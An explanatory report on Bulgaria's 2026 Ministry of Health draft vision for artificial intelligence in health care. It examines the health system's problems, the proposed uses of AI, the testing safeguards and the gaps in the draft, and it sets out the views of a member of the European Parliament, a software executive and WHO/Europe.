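# Bulgaria's 2026 proposal for artificial intelligence in health care

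## How the proposal came about and the health system it addresses

In February 2026 Bulgaria's Ministry of Health published a 16-page draft policy paper, *Визия за внедряване на изкуствен интелект в здравеопазването* ("Vision for the Introduction of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare", or "the vision"). The vision looks ahead to 2030 and describes where the ministry would like doctors, hospitals and public bodies to use artificial intelligence (AI). AI would be introduced in stages, and health professionals would keep the final decision. The paper is not legally binding and has no budget.

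The ministry posted the draft on its website and sent it to the Ministry of Electronic Governance for coordination, in which one department asks another for its opinion. The national news agency covered the announcement in BTA's *Health Ministry Develops Vision for Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and credited the initiative to the outgoing health minister, Silvi Kirilov. BTA gave the day only as "Monday", which was probably 16 February 2026, judging by the agency's sequential item numbers. The Health Ministry linked the coordination step to the coming application of EU rules on AI. The Electronic Governance Ministry has coordinated Bulgaria's general AI policy since December 2021, which helps explain why it received the draft. That policy is a 2020 concept paper, which OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* treats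 as the country's strategic document on AI.

The text has no date or list of authors, so Kirilov's "initiative" is the only public information about who wrote it. The numbering jumps from 5.4 to 5.6 and from part X to part XIII, which suggests haste. The ministry writes that the vision could go ahead given public and political consensus, an adopted roadmap, secured funding, a communication plan and a council to oversee the work, but it sets no date for any of these.

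Kirilov, born in 1950, is a urologist with a second degree in health management. His official biography, the Bulgarian government's *Silvi Kirilov*, lists earlier posts as executive director of three hospitals and head of the national transplant agency. He served in the cabinet of Prime Minister Rosen Zhelyazkov. According to Wikipedia's *Zhelyazkov Government*, this minority coalition took office in January 2025 and resigned on 11 December after weeks of protests over its economic policies and its perceived failure to tackle corruption. The ministers stayed in office until a successor government was ready. President Iliana Iotova then named Andrey Gyurov as caretaker prime minister, to govern until an election on 19 April, the eighth in five years, according to Lefkowitz's (2026) Reuters report, *Bulgaria's caretaker government takes over, pledges to secure conditions for fair elections*.

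Kirilov handed over the health ministry to the caretaker minister, Michail Okoliyski, on 19 February, according to BTA's *Ex-Health Minister Satisfied with Finished Projects but Admits Much Work Remains*. The electronic governance ministry, which had just received the draft, passed from Valentin Mundrov to George Sharkov the same day (BTA, *George Sharkov Assumes Office as Caretaker Minister of Electronic Governance*, 2026). If the public first heard of the vision on 16 February, its sponsor left office three days later.

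### Who pays, who runs the hospitals and who holds the data

Bulgaria has about 6.5 million people and one public insurer, the National Health Insurance Fund (NHIF). Employees and employers together pay 8% of income into it, and the state pays for pensioners, children and students. The NHIF buys most care at prices and volumes agreed with the medical, dental and pharmaceutical unions, while the state budget pays directly for emergency care and inpatient psychiatric care. This description follows *Overview of Bulgaria's health system*, a chapter by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD estimates that 6% of the population is uninsured, while Bulgarian official sources put the figure at 11 or 12%.

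Official fees are small, at €1.50 for a visit and about 50 cents for a day in hospital. But households paid 36% of all health spending out of pocket in 2023, and more than two-thirds of that went on medicines, according to the OECD's *The resilience and sustainability of Bulgaria's healthcare system*. Total health spending per head, adjusted for prices, was about half the OECD average.

Bulgaria had 338 hospital establishments with 56,925 beds at the end of 2025, according to the National Statistical Institute's *Health establishments as of 31.12. by statistical regions and districts*. The state owns the university and psychiatric hospitals and shares ownership of the district hospitals with the municipalities, which own many of the smaller hospitals. Private owners run most outpatient care and have driven part of the recent growth in hospital care. Even state hospitals operate as companies.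 BTA's *Competitions for State Representatives or Directors Must Be Held in 11 Hospitals* mentions 54 joint-stock companies attached to the Health Ministry. The ministry plans for the whole system, but providers govern themselves, so a hospital's own management will often decide whether to buy a scanner or a piece of software.

The ministry's strongest means of influencing all health care centres is the National Health Information System (NHIS), the central electronic system for records, referrals and prescriptions. All centres connect to it, and by 30 April 2025 it held more than 520 million electronic documents, the OECD reports. Kirilov had made work on the system a priority before the vision appeared. When it began issuing children's health cards electronically in September 2025, he said the aim was to "gradually reduce the administrative burden for all medical professionals" (National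 Health Information System, 2025).

Patients have been slower to join. eZdrave, the portal where they see their own records, had 130,000 active users at the time of the OECD's review, or 2% of the population. Logging in required an electronic signature, and getting one could mean a long trip to a regional health office or time off work. Mobile teams now go to workplaces and schools, and they signed up 945 people in the week of 9 to 13 February 2026, according to the National Health Information System (2026).

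### The ministry's list of problems and the OECD's figures

In its vision, the ministry lists accumulated "systemic deficits": weak prevention and late diagnosis, heavy paperwork, too few young staff and an ageing workforce, unequal access between regions, periodic shortages of medicines, and scattered, badly connected data. It adds that patients often feel they get too little care and must pay extra, and that closures of municipal hospitals worsen regional differences. The list contains no figures, but the two OECD chapters already cited and a third, *Access and quality of Bulgaria's healthcare system*, supply many.

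| Measure (2023 unless stated) | Bulgaria | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, years | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Deaths from treatable causes per 100,000 people | 161 | 77 |
| Doctors per 1,000 people | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Nurses per 1,000 people | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Hospital discharges per 1,000 people | 322 | 128 |
| Out-of-pocket share of health spending | 36% | 19% |
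| Women aged 50–69 with a mammogram in the past two years (2019) | 36% | 57% |
| People aged 50–74 with a stool test for bowel cancer in the past two years (2019) | 4% | 45% |
| People reporting an unmet medical need (2024) | 1.1% | 3.4% |

The figures support the ministry's account of prevention, which may even understate the problem. The death rate from treatable causes, which timely care can prevent, is twice the OECD average, and the death rate from stroke is higher than in any OECD country (244 per 100,000, against an OECD average of 54). This is partly due to a lack of funds, which meant that Bulgaria carried out only a small part of the activities planned in its 2021 to 2025 national programme, which included screening for cancer, heart disease and diabetes. The ministry scheduled what it called the first two national screening campaigns to start only in 2026, according to BTA's *Over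 300,000 Cancer Cases Registered in Bulgaria's National Health Information System*.

Bulgaria's largest shortage of health workers is in nursing. The country has more doctors per head than the OECD average, and its medical schools turn out 31 graduates per 100,000 people a year against an average of 14, though many of those graduates are foreign students. But it has half the usual number of nurses and trains only 7.6 new ones per 100,000 people, against 45.7. General practitioners and cancer specialists are also scarce, and emigration and ageing affect the whole workforce. A tool that saves radiologists' time would therefore relieve one kind of shortage but do little about the lack of nurses.

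Death rates and access to care vary widely across Bulgaria. In 2024, Vidin, in the north-west, recorded 24.5 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with 11.2 in the capital, Sofia. These rates are not adjusted for age, so older populations in the poorer regions probably account for part of the gap. Age cannot explain the differences in access to care. The number of general practitioners ranges from 0.31 per 1,000 people in Kardzhali to 0.83 in Pleven. An ambulance team can reach 87% of people in towns of more than 25,000 within eight minutes, but only 51% of those in settlements of fewer than 4,000.

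The remark about closing hospitals does not fit easily with the national figures for hospital beds, which rose from 6.6 per 1,000 people in 2012 to 8.6 in 2023 while most OECD countries cut theirs. Small municipal hospitals can close while private ones open elsewhere, so patients in remote towns may lose nearby care even though the country as a whole is not short of beds. Bulgaria has close to one hospital discharge a year for every three inhabitants, a remarkably high rate that the OECD attributes partly to how hospitals are paid. The NHIF pays them by "clinical pathways", fixed packages of treatment that require a stay of at least two days for the procedures it reimburses. As a result, hospitals spend almost nothing on outpatient treatment.

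The ministry writes that AI, with other technologies, could greatly reduce these problems and in some cases help to solve them completely. Some are problems of information, where AI has obvious uses such as sorting scans or drafting discharge letters. Others are problems of pay, training and insurance, where AI would help indirectly at best. Software cannot change a payment rule that rewards admission, and reading mammograms more accurately does not help the majority of women who have not had one.

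Few Bulgarians say they went without care because of price, distance or waiting times. The share is below the OECD average, though it rises from 0.3% in the richest fifth of households to 2.7% in the poorest. But patients pay heavily for care, above all for medicines, which is consistent with the ministry's remark about extra payments. The OECD also confirms the shortages of medicines, and diabetes drugs have been a particular concern in recent years.

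The 520 million documents in the NHIS do not fully answer the complaint about scattered data. The OECD found that officials make little use of the data for decisions and that researchers face slow administrative steps to get access to it. It also found that Bulgaria has no national set of indicators for the quality of care, and without them a hospital would struggle to tell whether an AI tool had improved anything.

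### The strategies already in place

Bulgaria already had plans for its health sector before February 2026, and the main one was the National Health Strategy 2030. BNR, the national radio, summarised the strategy's three priorities as promoting health and preventing disease, raising the quality of services, and specific fields such as children's health, cancer and psychiatric care. The health minister proposes such a strategy, the Council of Ministers approves it and parliament adopts it. The vision, by contrast, was a ministry paper awaiting another ministry's comments when it was published.

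A separate strategy for e-health and digitalisation runs from 2021 to 2030 according to its title, but the European Commission reports that the government adopted it only in January 2024, together with an action plan. The strategy provides the legal basis for online prescriptions, electronic records and telemedicine (remote care). By 2030 it is also meant to equip the NHIS for secondary use of data, meaning use for research, statistics or policy, and for cross-border exchange under the European Health Data Space, the EU's new system for access to health data.

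The vision covers much of the same ground, but the ministry does not present it as the AI chapter that the e-health strategy lacked. It mentions the need to align with e-health and e-government policy in general terms, but names neither the two health strategies nor the 2020 concept on AI. One of its three reasons for bringing in AI is that Bulgaria needs it to develop a comprehensive strategy for the digital transformation of the sector, although the government had adopted such a strategy two years earlier. The vision does not make clear whether the ministry considers that strategy inadequate or overlooked it. The answer would affect which document a hospital should follow where the two overlap.

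### Which of today's tools are AI

"Artificial intelligence" covers several techniques, two of which matter most here. One is machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. To teach a program to recognise tumours, programmers give it thousands of scans that doctors have labelled, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels closely enough to be useful on new scans. Its accuracy then depends heavily on whether the new patients and scanning machines resemble the ones it learned from.

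Generative AI is machine learning that produces new text, images or sound. The language models behind chatbots learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them draft a referral or summarise a patient's history. The same process can produce a fluent but false statement, which the ministry, like most of the field, calls a "hallucination".

The ministry's definition of AI in the vision also includes older "expert systems", which apply if–then rules written by people, and "agents", programs that carry out a series of tasks such as searching, summarising and filling in forms. An agent may work as a "co-pilot" that assists a person or as an "autopilot" that completes a process alone. Although this definition is broad, most of the ministry's own examples of AI in Bulgarian health care fall outside it.

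Bulgaria's health system uses robotic surgery systems in several university hospitals, telemedicine platforms for remote consultations, and online booking of appointments with specialists. The ministry describes this use as "fragmented", with no central coordination, common standards or shared plan.

A typical surgical robot is a remote-controlled instrument. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot's arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements more steadily and through smaller openings. Adding software that analyses video of the operation or guides the surgeon in real time makes the robot an AI system. The ministry lists both functions among future uses but does not claim that the robots now in Bulgarian hospitals have either.

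Telemedicine also doesn't necessarily involve AI. A video call between a doctor and a patient needs a camera, a secure connection and rules about who may treat whom. BNT's *Bulgaria Introduces Telemedicine with Strict Rules and Full Digital Traceability* describes the ordinance on these rules as the country's first official framework in this field. AI is involved when a program sorts patients by urgency before the call or monitors readings from a device at home. Of the three, online booking has the weakest claim to being AI, since showing a patient the free slots in a calendar requires only a database. A clinic could use machine learning to predict who will miss an appointment, but the ministry does not describe any such use.

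A better example comes from the hospital in Razlog, a small town in the south-west, where Zhelyazkov, then prime minister, opened a new computed tomography (CT) scanner. The Bulgarian government's *Prime Minister Rossen Jeliazkov inaugurates new CT scanner and mammograph* describes "integrated artificial intelligence" that helps to detect and follow structural changes in the body. The ministry puts this kind of image analysis first among its clinical uses. The announcement doesn't give the software's accuracy or describe what the radiologist does when it is wrong. It does suggest that one way AI reaches Bulgarian hospitals is as a feature of equipment they buy for other reasons. The vision has no inventory of such devices, and the ministry would have to begin with one to achieve the central coordination it wants.

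## What the ministry proposes and why

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health hopes AI will help medicine act earlier. Most patients now see a doctor after symptoms appear. In the vision, the ministry describes wearable or implanted sensors that would continuously track hundreds of measurements, and software that would detect worrying changes long before they became disease. It also expects AI to speed up diagnosis, make surgery more precise and take over some paperwork. Prevention is a sensible place for Bulgaria to start, given its poor record on screening.

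### Three reasons to act

The ministry's first reason is that other countries already use medical AI and Bulgaria could fall behind them, both in technology and in the way it organises care. The World Health Organization's European office surveyed the 53 governments in its region, which stretches into Central Asia. Of the 50 that replied, 32 were using AI to help with diagnosis and half had chatbots for patients, according to WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor’s AI safe?* (2025). The shares were higher among the 27 EU members, at 74% for diagnosis and 63% for chatbots, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, a United Nations summary of WHO/Europe data. WHO/Europe collected the data between June 2024 and March 2025, so the shares have probably risen since.

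The survey counts countries, however, and a country may use AI only a little. According to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz's *AI integration in healthcare* (2025), Italy and the United Kingdom reported only informal use in diagnosis, in a few clinics and without official policies. Spain, Poland and Belgium were still running trials.

The ministry also writes that experience abroad clearly shows a return on investment in all clinical and administrative processes. It names Australia, Israel, China, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden and Japan, but cites no study, tool or sum of money from any of them. There are good examples of savings on single tasks, but they don't establish a return in every process. In Slovakia, for instance, software that outlines a patient's organs before radiotherapy halved the time cancer doctors spent on this outlining, according to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz.

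The second reason is EU law. The ministry argues that Bulgaria should align its policy with the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), the regulation that creates the European Health Data Space, and a directive on liability for defective products. It says this would help make AI tools safe, legally sound and able to exchange data. The EU rules will apply to Bulgarian hospitals whether or not Bulgaria has a policy, and a hospital that ignores them when buying software may have to replace it. In the WHO/Europe survey, 86% of governments named legal uncertainty as an obstacle, more than named any other, while 78% named lack of money. The Bulgarian ministry, by contrast, already calls the EU framework "clear".

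The third reason is the need for one national strategy. The ministry writes that Bulgaria needs AI in order to work out a full strategy for digital health, make the system more efficient and transparent, and get existing and future technologies to work together. Normally, a strategy would come first and show where AI was needed.

The argument is stronger if it starts from the ministry's complaint that today's use of AI is fragmented. Hospitals largely choose their own equipment, so two of them could easily buy programs that cannot exchange results. If each recorded errors only for itself, neither would learn from the other's. The common standards and audits the ministry asks for would address both problems. Only four of the 50 governments in the WHO/Europe survey had a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more were preparing one. Hans Kluge, who heads WHO's European office, was still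 citing that 8% in July 2026. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (2026), he calls the gap between using AI and governing it "the defining challenge of AI in health right now". Bulgaria may be late to adopt the technology, but a working strategy would put it ahead of most of the region in governing it.

### What the ministry wants to prevent

The ministry does not want automated decisions to replace the skills of doctors and other health workers. AI may only add to those skills, and professionals keep the final decision. The ministry also rejects "uncontrolled technological systems" in a field as sensitive as health, because they can be biased, make mistakes and invent answers.

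The ministry's third worry, less common in government papers, is the "cognitive closure" of students and young doctors within whatever a particular platform offers. If a program shows a trainee three likely diagnoses for a patient with chest pain, the trainee may weigh those three carefully and never think of a fourth. Someone who has always worked with the program may lack the years of other cases that an experienced doctor can draw on. Elsewhere in the vision, the ministry adds that AI could displace mental effort, lasting memory and critical thinking, and that patients are also at risk.

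For this reason the ministry would allow the introduction of AI only if students, teachers, medical staff and administrators all have "AI literacy", meaning that they know how these systems fail as well as how to operate them. Read strictly, this condition would delay almost any introduction of AI, because the ministry sets no minimum standard and does not limit the requirement to the people who use a given tool. Most countries could not meet it, since according to Kluge one in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify and one in four does so afterwards.

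Finally, the ministry says it will not permit the uncontrolled and purely commercial use of unverified platforms and health data. It calls this an insurmountable principle, but the wording leaves companies plenty of room. The ministry supports partnerships between universities, hospitals, drug makers, software firms and start-ups, which would test products in real clinics under the supervision of the ministry, the medicines agency and ethics committees. It objects to companies selling untested products to hospitals or exploiting patients' data without oversight. The ministry does not explain when a use becomes "purely" commercial, but a firm could presumably sell a well-tested scan reader at a profit.

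### What AI would do

The ministry lists uses for AI in almost every part of health care.

For prevention, a wearable device would collect readings and a program would estimate the wearer's chance of falling ill. The ministry mentions readings from breath, sweat, urine, blood, heart rhythm and blood pressure, which would be used to predict diseases such as cancer, arthritis and pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs). It does not separate predictions that doctors can already make from those that researchers are still working on. For people who are already ill, similar software would track diabetes, heart failure or asthma from day to day and check for signs that a cancer has returned.

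In medical imaging, software would mark suspicious spots on scans, trace their outlines and move the most urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, would scan whole slides into a computer so that a program could examine them too. Laboratories would use AI to check the quality of their results, and dentists would use it to read X-rays and plan implants or braces.

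Clinical decision support is software that suggests a diagnosis, risk or treatment to a health professional. The ministry wants it to help professionals take a patient's history, organise the data, make a diagnosis and choose a therapy. One clear example is an early alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a delay of hours can affect the outcome. The program would monitor the patient's readings and alert staff when the readings began to resemble those of earlier patients who developed sepsis. Another program would check prescriptions for drugs that interact badly or that the patient should not take.

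Surgeons would use AI to plan and rehearse an operation beforehand. During the operation it would help them navigate.

In emergency care, a program would help dispatchers by sorting incoming calls by urgency and matching them with the location of ambulance crews. This addresses a known problem, that ambulances are slow to reach small settlements. Positioning crews better could shorten some journeys, but it could not make up for a lack of crews.

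Hospital managers would get forecasts of how many beds they will need, timetables for operating theatres and help in tracing infections that spread on the wards. The ministry also lists "dehospitalisation", or moving care out of hospital. A program might well identify patients who could safely go home or avoid admission. But a hospital that followed such advice could lose money under the NHIF's payment rules.

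Offices in the ministry, the regional health inspectorates and the NHIF would also use AI for correspondence, summaries, supply chains and finance. Some of these entries are too short to interpret. One concerns an inspectorate "for resolving conflicts", but the ministry does not specify whose conflicts. Another is "prior authorisations", which normally means an insurer's approval before a treatment. The ministry does not say whether AI would only gather the documents for an approval, which is office work, or could also refuse one, which would affect a patient's care.

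In public health, AI would search immunisation records for people who have missed a vaccine. It would also look for early signs of epidemics, including those of diseases carried by insects and ticks, and analyse how climate change affects illness.

In districts without mental health specialists, AI would direct people to digital cognitive behavioural therapy, in which an app helps patients learn to change harmful patterns of thought and behaviour. For people with disabilities, the ministry mentions aids for speech, hearing and movement, including "smart" artificial limbs.

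In drug research, AI would search for new medicines and new uses of old ones. The ministry also lists "synthetic controls" for clinical trials. In an ordinary trial, one group of patients receives the new drug and a comparison group does not. With a synthetic control, researchers build all or part of the comparison group from the records of earlier patients, so fewer volunteers go without the drug. The method works only if the earlier patients were comparable to those in the trial, which again depends on good data.

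### Stricter conditions for genes and the brain

The ministry sets special conditions for AI in genomics, the study of a person's whole set of genes, and in pharmacogenomics, which uses genes to choose a drug or dose. In a footnote, it describes these uses as "indicative" and would allow them only with a clear, transparent and broad public consensus at the global and European levels, a strict legal framework, and effective safeguards against abuses of human life, rights and dignity.

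No other use in the vision has to meet such a high standard, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a global consensus exists. The condition is also in tension with the ministry's own plans, which include personal prevention plans that draw on genomics and, under personalised medicine, "polygenic risk scores", which add up the small effects of many genes. The ministry does not say whether the footnote covers these uses. In the introduction it asks only that genomics stay within what is scientifically and ethically permissible. A hospital that wanted to use a genetic test together with a dosing program would not know which standard applied.

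For neurotechnology, meaning devices that measure or alter activity in the brain and nerves, the ministry requires "especially high" protection of dignity, personal autonomy and the privacy of the mind. It mentions paralysis, blindness and obesity as conditions such devices might affect, along with the "materialisation of thoughts", but proposes no particular use in Bulgaria. It refers to the positions of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, and to the international debate on "neurorights". UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, three months before the vision appeared. The recommendation is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, so Bulgaria would have to write its own enforceable rules.

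### Methods and platforms

The methods in the vision range from fixed rules to programs that act by themselves. A rule-based expert system could contain a clinical guideline that recommends a specific treatment for patients with certain symptoms and a certain test result. Anyone who doubts the answer can look up the rule that produced it. Machine learning already works well in medical imaging, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. The ministry accepts such "black boxes" provided that extra tools and procedures make their results explainable enough for people to check, correct or switch off the system.

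Language software would write discharge letters, patient histories and protocols in Bulgarian. The ministry also proposes reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of decisions and adjusts them according to the results. It could suit drug dosing, where a patient's response to one dose helps predict the response to the next. A program that learns by trial and error could hurt a patient, and the ministry would allow it only in a setting that doctors strictly control.

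The ministry would let some AI agents complete a whole process alone, and gives producing documents as an example. It writes that human oversight "can" apply to both these agents and those that only assist a person. This wording is weaker than its promise to keep uncontrolled systems out of health care, which seems to require oversight every time. Documents can affect care, since the next doctor will rely on the list of medicines in a discharge letter.

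The ministry then sorts AI products into four kinds of platform according to their purpose and risk.

| Platform | Purpose | What the ministry says about data and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Diagnosis, treatment, emergency care, monitoring | The most sensitive data; the strictest testing, traceability and control |
| Administrative | Schedules, beds, supplies, finance, documents | Data vary with the use; checks and data security |
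| Research | Policy, science, innovation | Mostly data without names or other direct identifiers |
| Patient-facing | Self-monitoring, prevention, digital therapy | Strict informed consent and control of access |

The ministry places clinical platforms in the AI Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the law's strictest duties short of a ban. Stricter rules for clinical platforms make sense, because a missed tumour usually does more harm than a mistake in a staff timetable. But one product can belong to several kinds of platform. Readings from a patient's watch may go into the medical record, help a doctor choose a treatment and later be stored in a research database. The ministry does not explain which safeguards would then apply, though the safest interpretation would be to follow the strictest.

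Patient-facing platforms are the weakest part of the scheme. Consent and access rules protect a user's data, but they don't show that an app gives good advice. The ministry warns in a footnote that people who use medical apps instead of seeing a doctor may get a late diagnosis, treat themselves wrongly or overlook dangerous symptoms. It proposes an information campaign to distinguish general health information from medical care. It does not discuss chatbots for patients, although these were the second most common use of AI in the WHO/Europe survey and any Bulgarian with a phone can already ask one a medical question.

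### Evidence before wide use

The ministry's main safeguard is the medical rule *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm". Before an AI tool is widely used, it must undergo a clinical assessment and a pilot, and there must be clear evidence that it helps. For every model, the expected clinical benefit must also outweigh the risk, and there must be a way to notice harmful effects early and limit them.

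In a later chapter on funding, the ministry says a new tool would begin as a pilot project, move to one or several regions and reach the whole country only if the results were good. Each step would require an analysis of the tool's effects, costs and risks before any more money was spent. The analysis would cover savings, such as those from shorter hospital stays and fewer repeated tests, as well as quality of life, staff productivity and equal access. Audits would continue after the launch, and hospitals would need a backup, on paper if necessary, for when a system failed or had to be shut down.

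To test a sepsis alarm, for example, a hospital could first run the program on old records to see how many cases it would have caught and how often it would have raised a false alarm. The hospital could then try it on a few wards to see whether patients were treated sooner and fewer died. This trial matters because even an accurate alarm does not help patients if tired nurses learn to ignore it. If the results held up in several hospitals of different sizes, the ministry would have a good reason to pay for the program nationally.

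The rule is a good one, and WHO/Europe gives governments similar advice, which is to test AI for safety, fairness and effectiveness in real conditions before it reaches patients. Even a product that has done well abroad is worth testing in Bulgaria, because Bulgarian patients and machines may differ from those its training data came from. The ministry accepts this and recommends a national platform for such tests.

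But the ministry leaves out details needed to enforce the rule. It does not define "clear evidence", so one hospital could require a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients get the new tool, while another accepts a manufacturer's brochure. Nor does the ministry say how large the benefit must be or who may stop a tool from moving to the next stage. It also doesn't mention tools already used on patients, such as the AI in the new scanner at Razlog.

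The first-do-no-harm rule also conflicts with the ministry's enthusiasm. If all clinical and administrative uses had already proved beneficial in eight countries, pilots would mainly be for adapting products to local conditions. The rule is instead based on the assumption that a tool may not help at all, a much safer assumption for a hospital deciding what to buy.

### A long list with few priorities

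The vision is more a catalogue than a plan. It sets out eleven main goals, then lists ten fields of use in one chapter and eleven areas of application in another. These two lists overlap a good deal; both include bed management and radiology, for example. The ministry says that it does not claim to cover everything, that it describes the technology as of the end of 2025, and that it will have to update the text.

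The proposal does not rank the uses of AI or set a date or target for any of them, apart from the general horizon of 2030. Smart artificial limbs and stroke care could therefore compete for the same money on equal terms. The research chapter comes closest to giving a principle for choosing, since the ministry wants university projects to focus on the greatest burdens on the health system. It does not name those burdens, though stroke would be an obvious candidate given Bulgaria's death rate from it.

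Other governments have set priorities. In the WHO survey, 70% gave "major relevance" to improving patient care and 62% to relieving pressure on staff, but only 38% to reducing inequalities and 24% to research and drug discovery, according to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz. WHO/Europe found that about half had picked priority areas for AI in health and a quarter had set aside money for them. The Bulgarian ministry's announcement, as BTA reported it, was also more selective than the vision. It led with early diagnosis and prevention, image analysis, decision support, hospital processes and paperwork, and left out neurotechnology and dentistry.

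The "first steps" at the end of the vision also do not specify which AI tool a hospital should try first. The ministry lists a communication plan, unequal access to technology between the centre and the regions, and public acceptance. The last two are problems rather than steps, although the ministry suggests measures for each, such as dedicated funding for regional and municipal hospitals.

The wording also varies in strength, and not every item is a promise. The ministry writes that it "will" develop courses for students and doctors, but that it would be "expedient" to set up a national fund for medical AI and a council on ethics. It says only that the vision as a whole "could" go ahead.

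Some of the gaps in the draft's numbering are probably harmless. The first chapter goes from 1.1 to 1.3, but an unnumbered heading between them, on global and national trends, was presumably meant to be 1.2. No such heading fills the gap at section 5.5, between testing and cybersecurity, or at chapters XI and XII. Those two chapters would have come between the list of applications and the conditions for carrying them out, where one might expect a timetable, a budget or a division of responsibilities. The published draft contains none of these. The ministry may have cut the two chapters or misnumbered the final one.

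## What others want from medical AI in Bulgaria

The vision leaves open who would pay for medical AI, which uses should come first and which rules Bulgaria needs beforehand. Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, is most concerned with funding. Dejan Nenov, an executive at a software company, wants AI to take over some of doctors' routine work soon, and WHO/Europe's Hans Kluge gives priority to the rules. None of them was replying to the vision. Vigenin and Nenov were discussing Bulgarian health care in general, and Kluge was discussing WHO's whole European region.

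### Small hospitals and public money

Vigenin belongs to the Socialists and Democrats group and sits on the European Parliament's public health committee. In November 2026 he spoke at AI EXPO Bulgaria, a technology forum, where he asked how AI could help find diseases early and treat more patients without remaining limited to a few large hospitals and the richest health systems. The newspaper Duma (2026) published his remarks in an article that ends with his parliamentary group's contact details, so the text probably came from the group.

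Vigenin's main example is a small municipal hospital that uses software to analyse scans. The software would support the local doctor and make it easier to consult a specialist at a university hospital. If a lung scan showed a suspicious spot, a specialist could give an opinion before anyone decided whether the patient needed to travel. Vigenin expects such systems to shorten the wait for a diagnosis and save patients unnecessary journeys.

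The argument is persuasive in Bulgaria, where hospitals largely buy their own equipment. Those with money will probably buy good software first. If it works, patients who already live near specialists will gain the most, and the gap between regions will widen.

Vigenin wants the state to put part of each year's increase in health spending into early diagnosis, prevention and new technology, which he expects to lower costs in the long run. He thinks EU funds could help but could not replace the state's responsibility. He doesn't name a sum or say what should receive less. The same increase could pay for more nurses, whom a remote hospital may need more than software.

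The ministry also suggests dedicated funding for regional and municipal hospitals, but as one measure among many. Vigenin would judge whether AI is worth having by whether patients get a diagnosis faster, doctors work more efficiently and people in smaller places can get treatment more easily.

The polling agency Trend found some public support for his priorities when it interviewed 1,003 adults face to face between 3 and 10 February 2026, just before the vision appeared. When asked about the main problems in health care, 41% named a shortage of specialists and 25% named unequal access across regions, according to BTA's *Healthcare Costs Considered Heavy Burden by Some 800,000 Bulgarians* (2026). The most common answer, at 45%, was informal payments or corruption, which scan-reading software would not address. Almost half (47%) wanted the NHIF to cover imaging such as mammograms and CT scans,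 or to pay more of the cost, so paying for the scan may be the first obstacle for them.

### AI agents for patient intake

Nenov, senior vice president of healthcare at the Bulgarian software company Sirma Group, wants a patient's first clinical contact to be with an AI agent. He argues for this in Sirma's *Healthcare Delivery Must Begin Before the Doctor Walks In*, an undated article based on an interview for the publication *Kapital Zdrave*. He has a direct commercial interest, since the article presents two Sirma products, Sirma.AI and Medrec:M Clinic, as early versions of what he recommends.

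Before the appointment, the agent would ask the patient about symptoms, past illnesses, operations, medicines, allergies and family history. It would ask follow-up questions, organise the answers into a record and flag anything worrying. The doctor would receive a short summary to check, correct or reject, and could spend more of the visit on diagnosis and treatment.

Nenov argues that qualified clinicians' time is the scarcest resource in medicine and that health systems waste it on collecting histories and filling in forms. Earlier software often moved this work from paper to a screen without reducing it. Bulgaria cannot solve the problem just by spending more, he writes, so it should start now with narrow, frequent tasks such as intake, referrals and follow-up summaries. On this view, delay also does harm, because doctors keep losing hours they could spend with patients.

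He wants limits on AI. Doctors would remain accountable for clinical decisions and could trace everything in a summary back to the original documents. Human oversight would depend on the risk. An agent could have more freedom in intake, paperwork and directing patients to the right service, and less as cases became more complex.

Nenov's argument is weakest where he treats intake as low-risk, because he also wants the agents to judge how urgent each case is. If a patient described a heart attack as indigestion and the agent put the case at the back of the queue, the doctor might read the summary too late. The article gives no figures for the time Sirma's products save or the mistakes they make. Nenov does propose judging each new system by its results, including less administrative work, faster responses to danger and fewer unnecessary visits. A hospital could ask Sirma for figures on these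 results before buying.

### Rules that keep up with use

On 15 July 2026 the Bulgarian health news site Zdrave.net quoted Kluge in a headline as saying that the lack of AI regulation in health care "is measured in harmed patients". His statement to the press in Lisbon that day was less blunt: "The longer governance lags behind deployment, the higher the human cost."

Kluge said patients could be harmed if a biased algorithm produces a wrong diagnosis, or if health workers who have learned to trust a system they cannot question make mistakes outside their control. He thinks both would also damage public trust in health care as a whole.

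Kluge praised software in the Portuguese city of Coimbra that helps clinicians find chest diseases and broken bones faster. But he wants every country that uses AI in health care to have a strategy, staff training and liability standards, which determine who is responsible when a system fails. Only 8% of countries in the region have such standards, according to Zdrave.net. Almost 40% have no ethical guidance on AI in health, and fewer than half have checked whether their laws are suitable.

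Kluge's concern overlaps with Vigenin's. In a statement published by WHO/Europe, he warned that without clear strategies, privacy, legal protections and AI education, AI could deepen inequality.

Another WHO/Europe report recommends that governments judge their progress on AI in health by how ready they are to govern it, not by how fast they introduce it, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. The report came out of a five-week online discussion in late 2025 among participants from 105 countries. Its recommendation weakens the Bulgarian ministry's argument that the country must act because others already use the technology.

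The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), based in Brussels, has also argued for binding rules. In March 2026 it objected to proposed changes to the AI Act that could have removed safeguards for AI in medical devices. Its president, Ole Johan Bakke, warned that losing the rules on human oversight could erode doctors' trust and slow the adoption of AI (CPME, *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices*, 2026). CPME's general assembly then adopted amendments to keep medical devices under the Act's high-risk requirements (CPME, *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety*, 2026). If Bakke is right, strict rules could help companies like Sirma by making doctors more willing to use their products.

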